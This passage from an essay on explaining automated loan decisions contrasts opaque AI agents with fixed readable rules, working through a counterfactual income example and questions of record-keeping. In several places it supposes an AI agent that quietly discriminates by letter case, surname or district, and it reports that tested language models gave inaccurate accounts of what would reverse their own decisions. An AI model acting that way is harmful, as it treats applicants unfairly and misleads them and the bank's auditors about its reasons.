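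Stored test results cover only the questions that someone thought to ask. Suppose the bank discovers in 2028 that the agent marks down forms typed in capital letters. The bank can't tell from the four results alone which past applicants this affected, but it can test all the past forms if it kept them and can still run the model. The bank should therefore fix in advance the question that its official attributions will answer, but record more than it needs for that question.

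### Systems that run their written rules

The bank could avoid most of this by letting a fixed rule make the decision. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this approach in 2019, arguing that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, instead of adding explanations to opaque models afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be the model itself, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also denied that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly on structured data such as most of a loan form.

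A bank might use a rule that refuses a loan if the instalments exceed 15% of monthly income or the payment history contains a default, and otherwise approves it. A man with a clean history earns £9,000 a year, or £750 a month, so his limit is £112.50. His instalments would be £260 a month, and the bank refuses the loan. Dividing £260 by 0.15 gives about £1,733 a month, so he would have got the loan with an income of £20,800 a year. Raising his income to that level is the smallest change in income that reverses the decision. The language models that Mayne and colleagues tested seldom found the smallest change that would reverse their own decisions. The bank can also keep a much smaller record than it would need for a language model. It needs the inputs, their sources and the version of the rule, but no random draws or token probabilities, and any computer can repeat the calculation in 2036.

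The documented rule must be the one the system actually runs. This needs checking because, in CK's case, the "equal weighting" that the company described didn't account for the result. Storing the rule with a version number and a hash, as in Mahale's fourth requirement, lets an auditor compare the documented rule with the one that ran. A readable rule also explains only what happens after it receives its inputs. If a language model extracts the applicant's income from her payslips, it might extract a lower figure from an ambiguous payslip when the address is in district A. Checking that step would still require the full record.

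The explanation of a fixed rule's decision can be correct even when the rule misses causes that its designers didn't foresee, which is the usual objection to such rules. An applicant may have a good income and a clean history but work for a company that has just announced its closure. The rule approves her and she can't repay. The bank has made a bad loan, but its explanation of the approval is still correct because the closure played no part in it. If the bank instead keeps an opaque agent and tests it against a fixed list of factors that leaves out surnames, and the agent reacts to surnames, the bank will give some applicants the wrong reason for their refusal. With a fixed rule, unforeseen causes therefore affect the quality of the lending, which the bank will notice when borrowers stop paying. Nothing in its accounts would reveal the wrong reasons given for the opaque agent's refusals.
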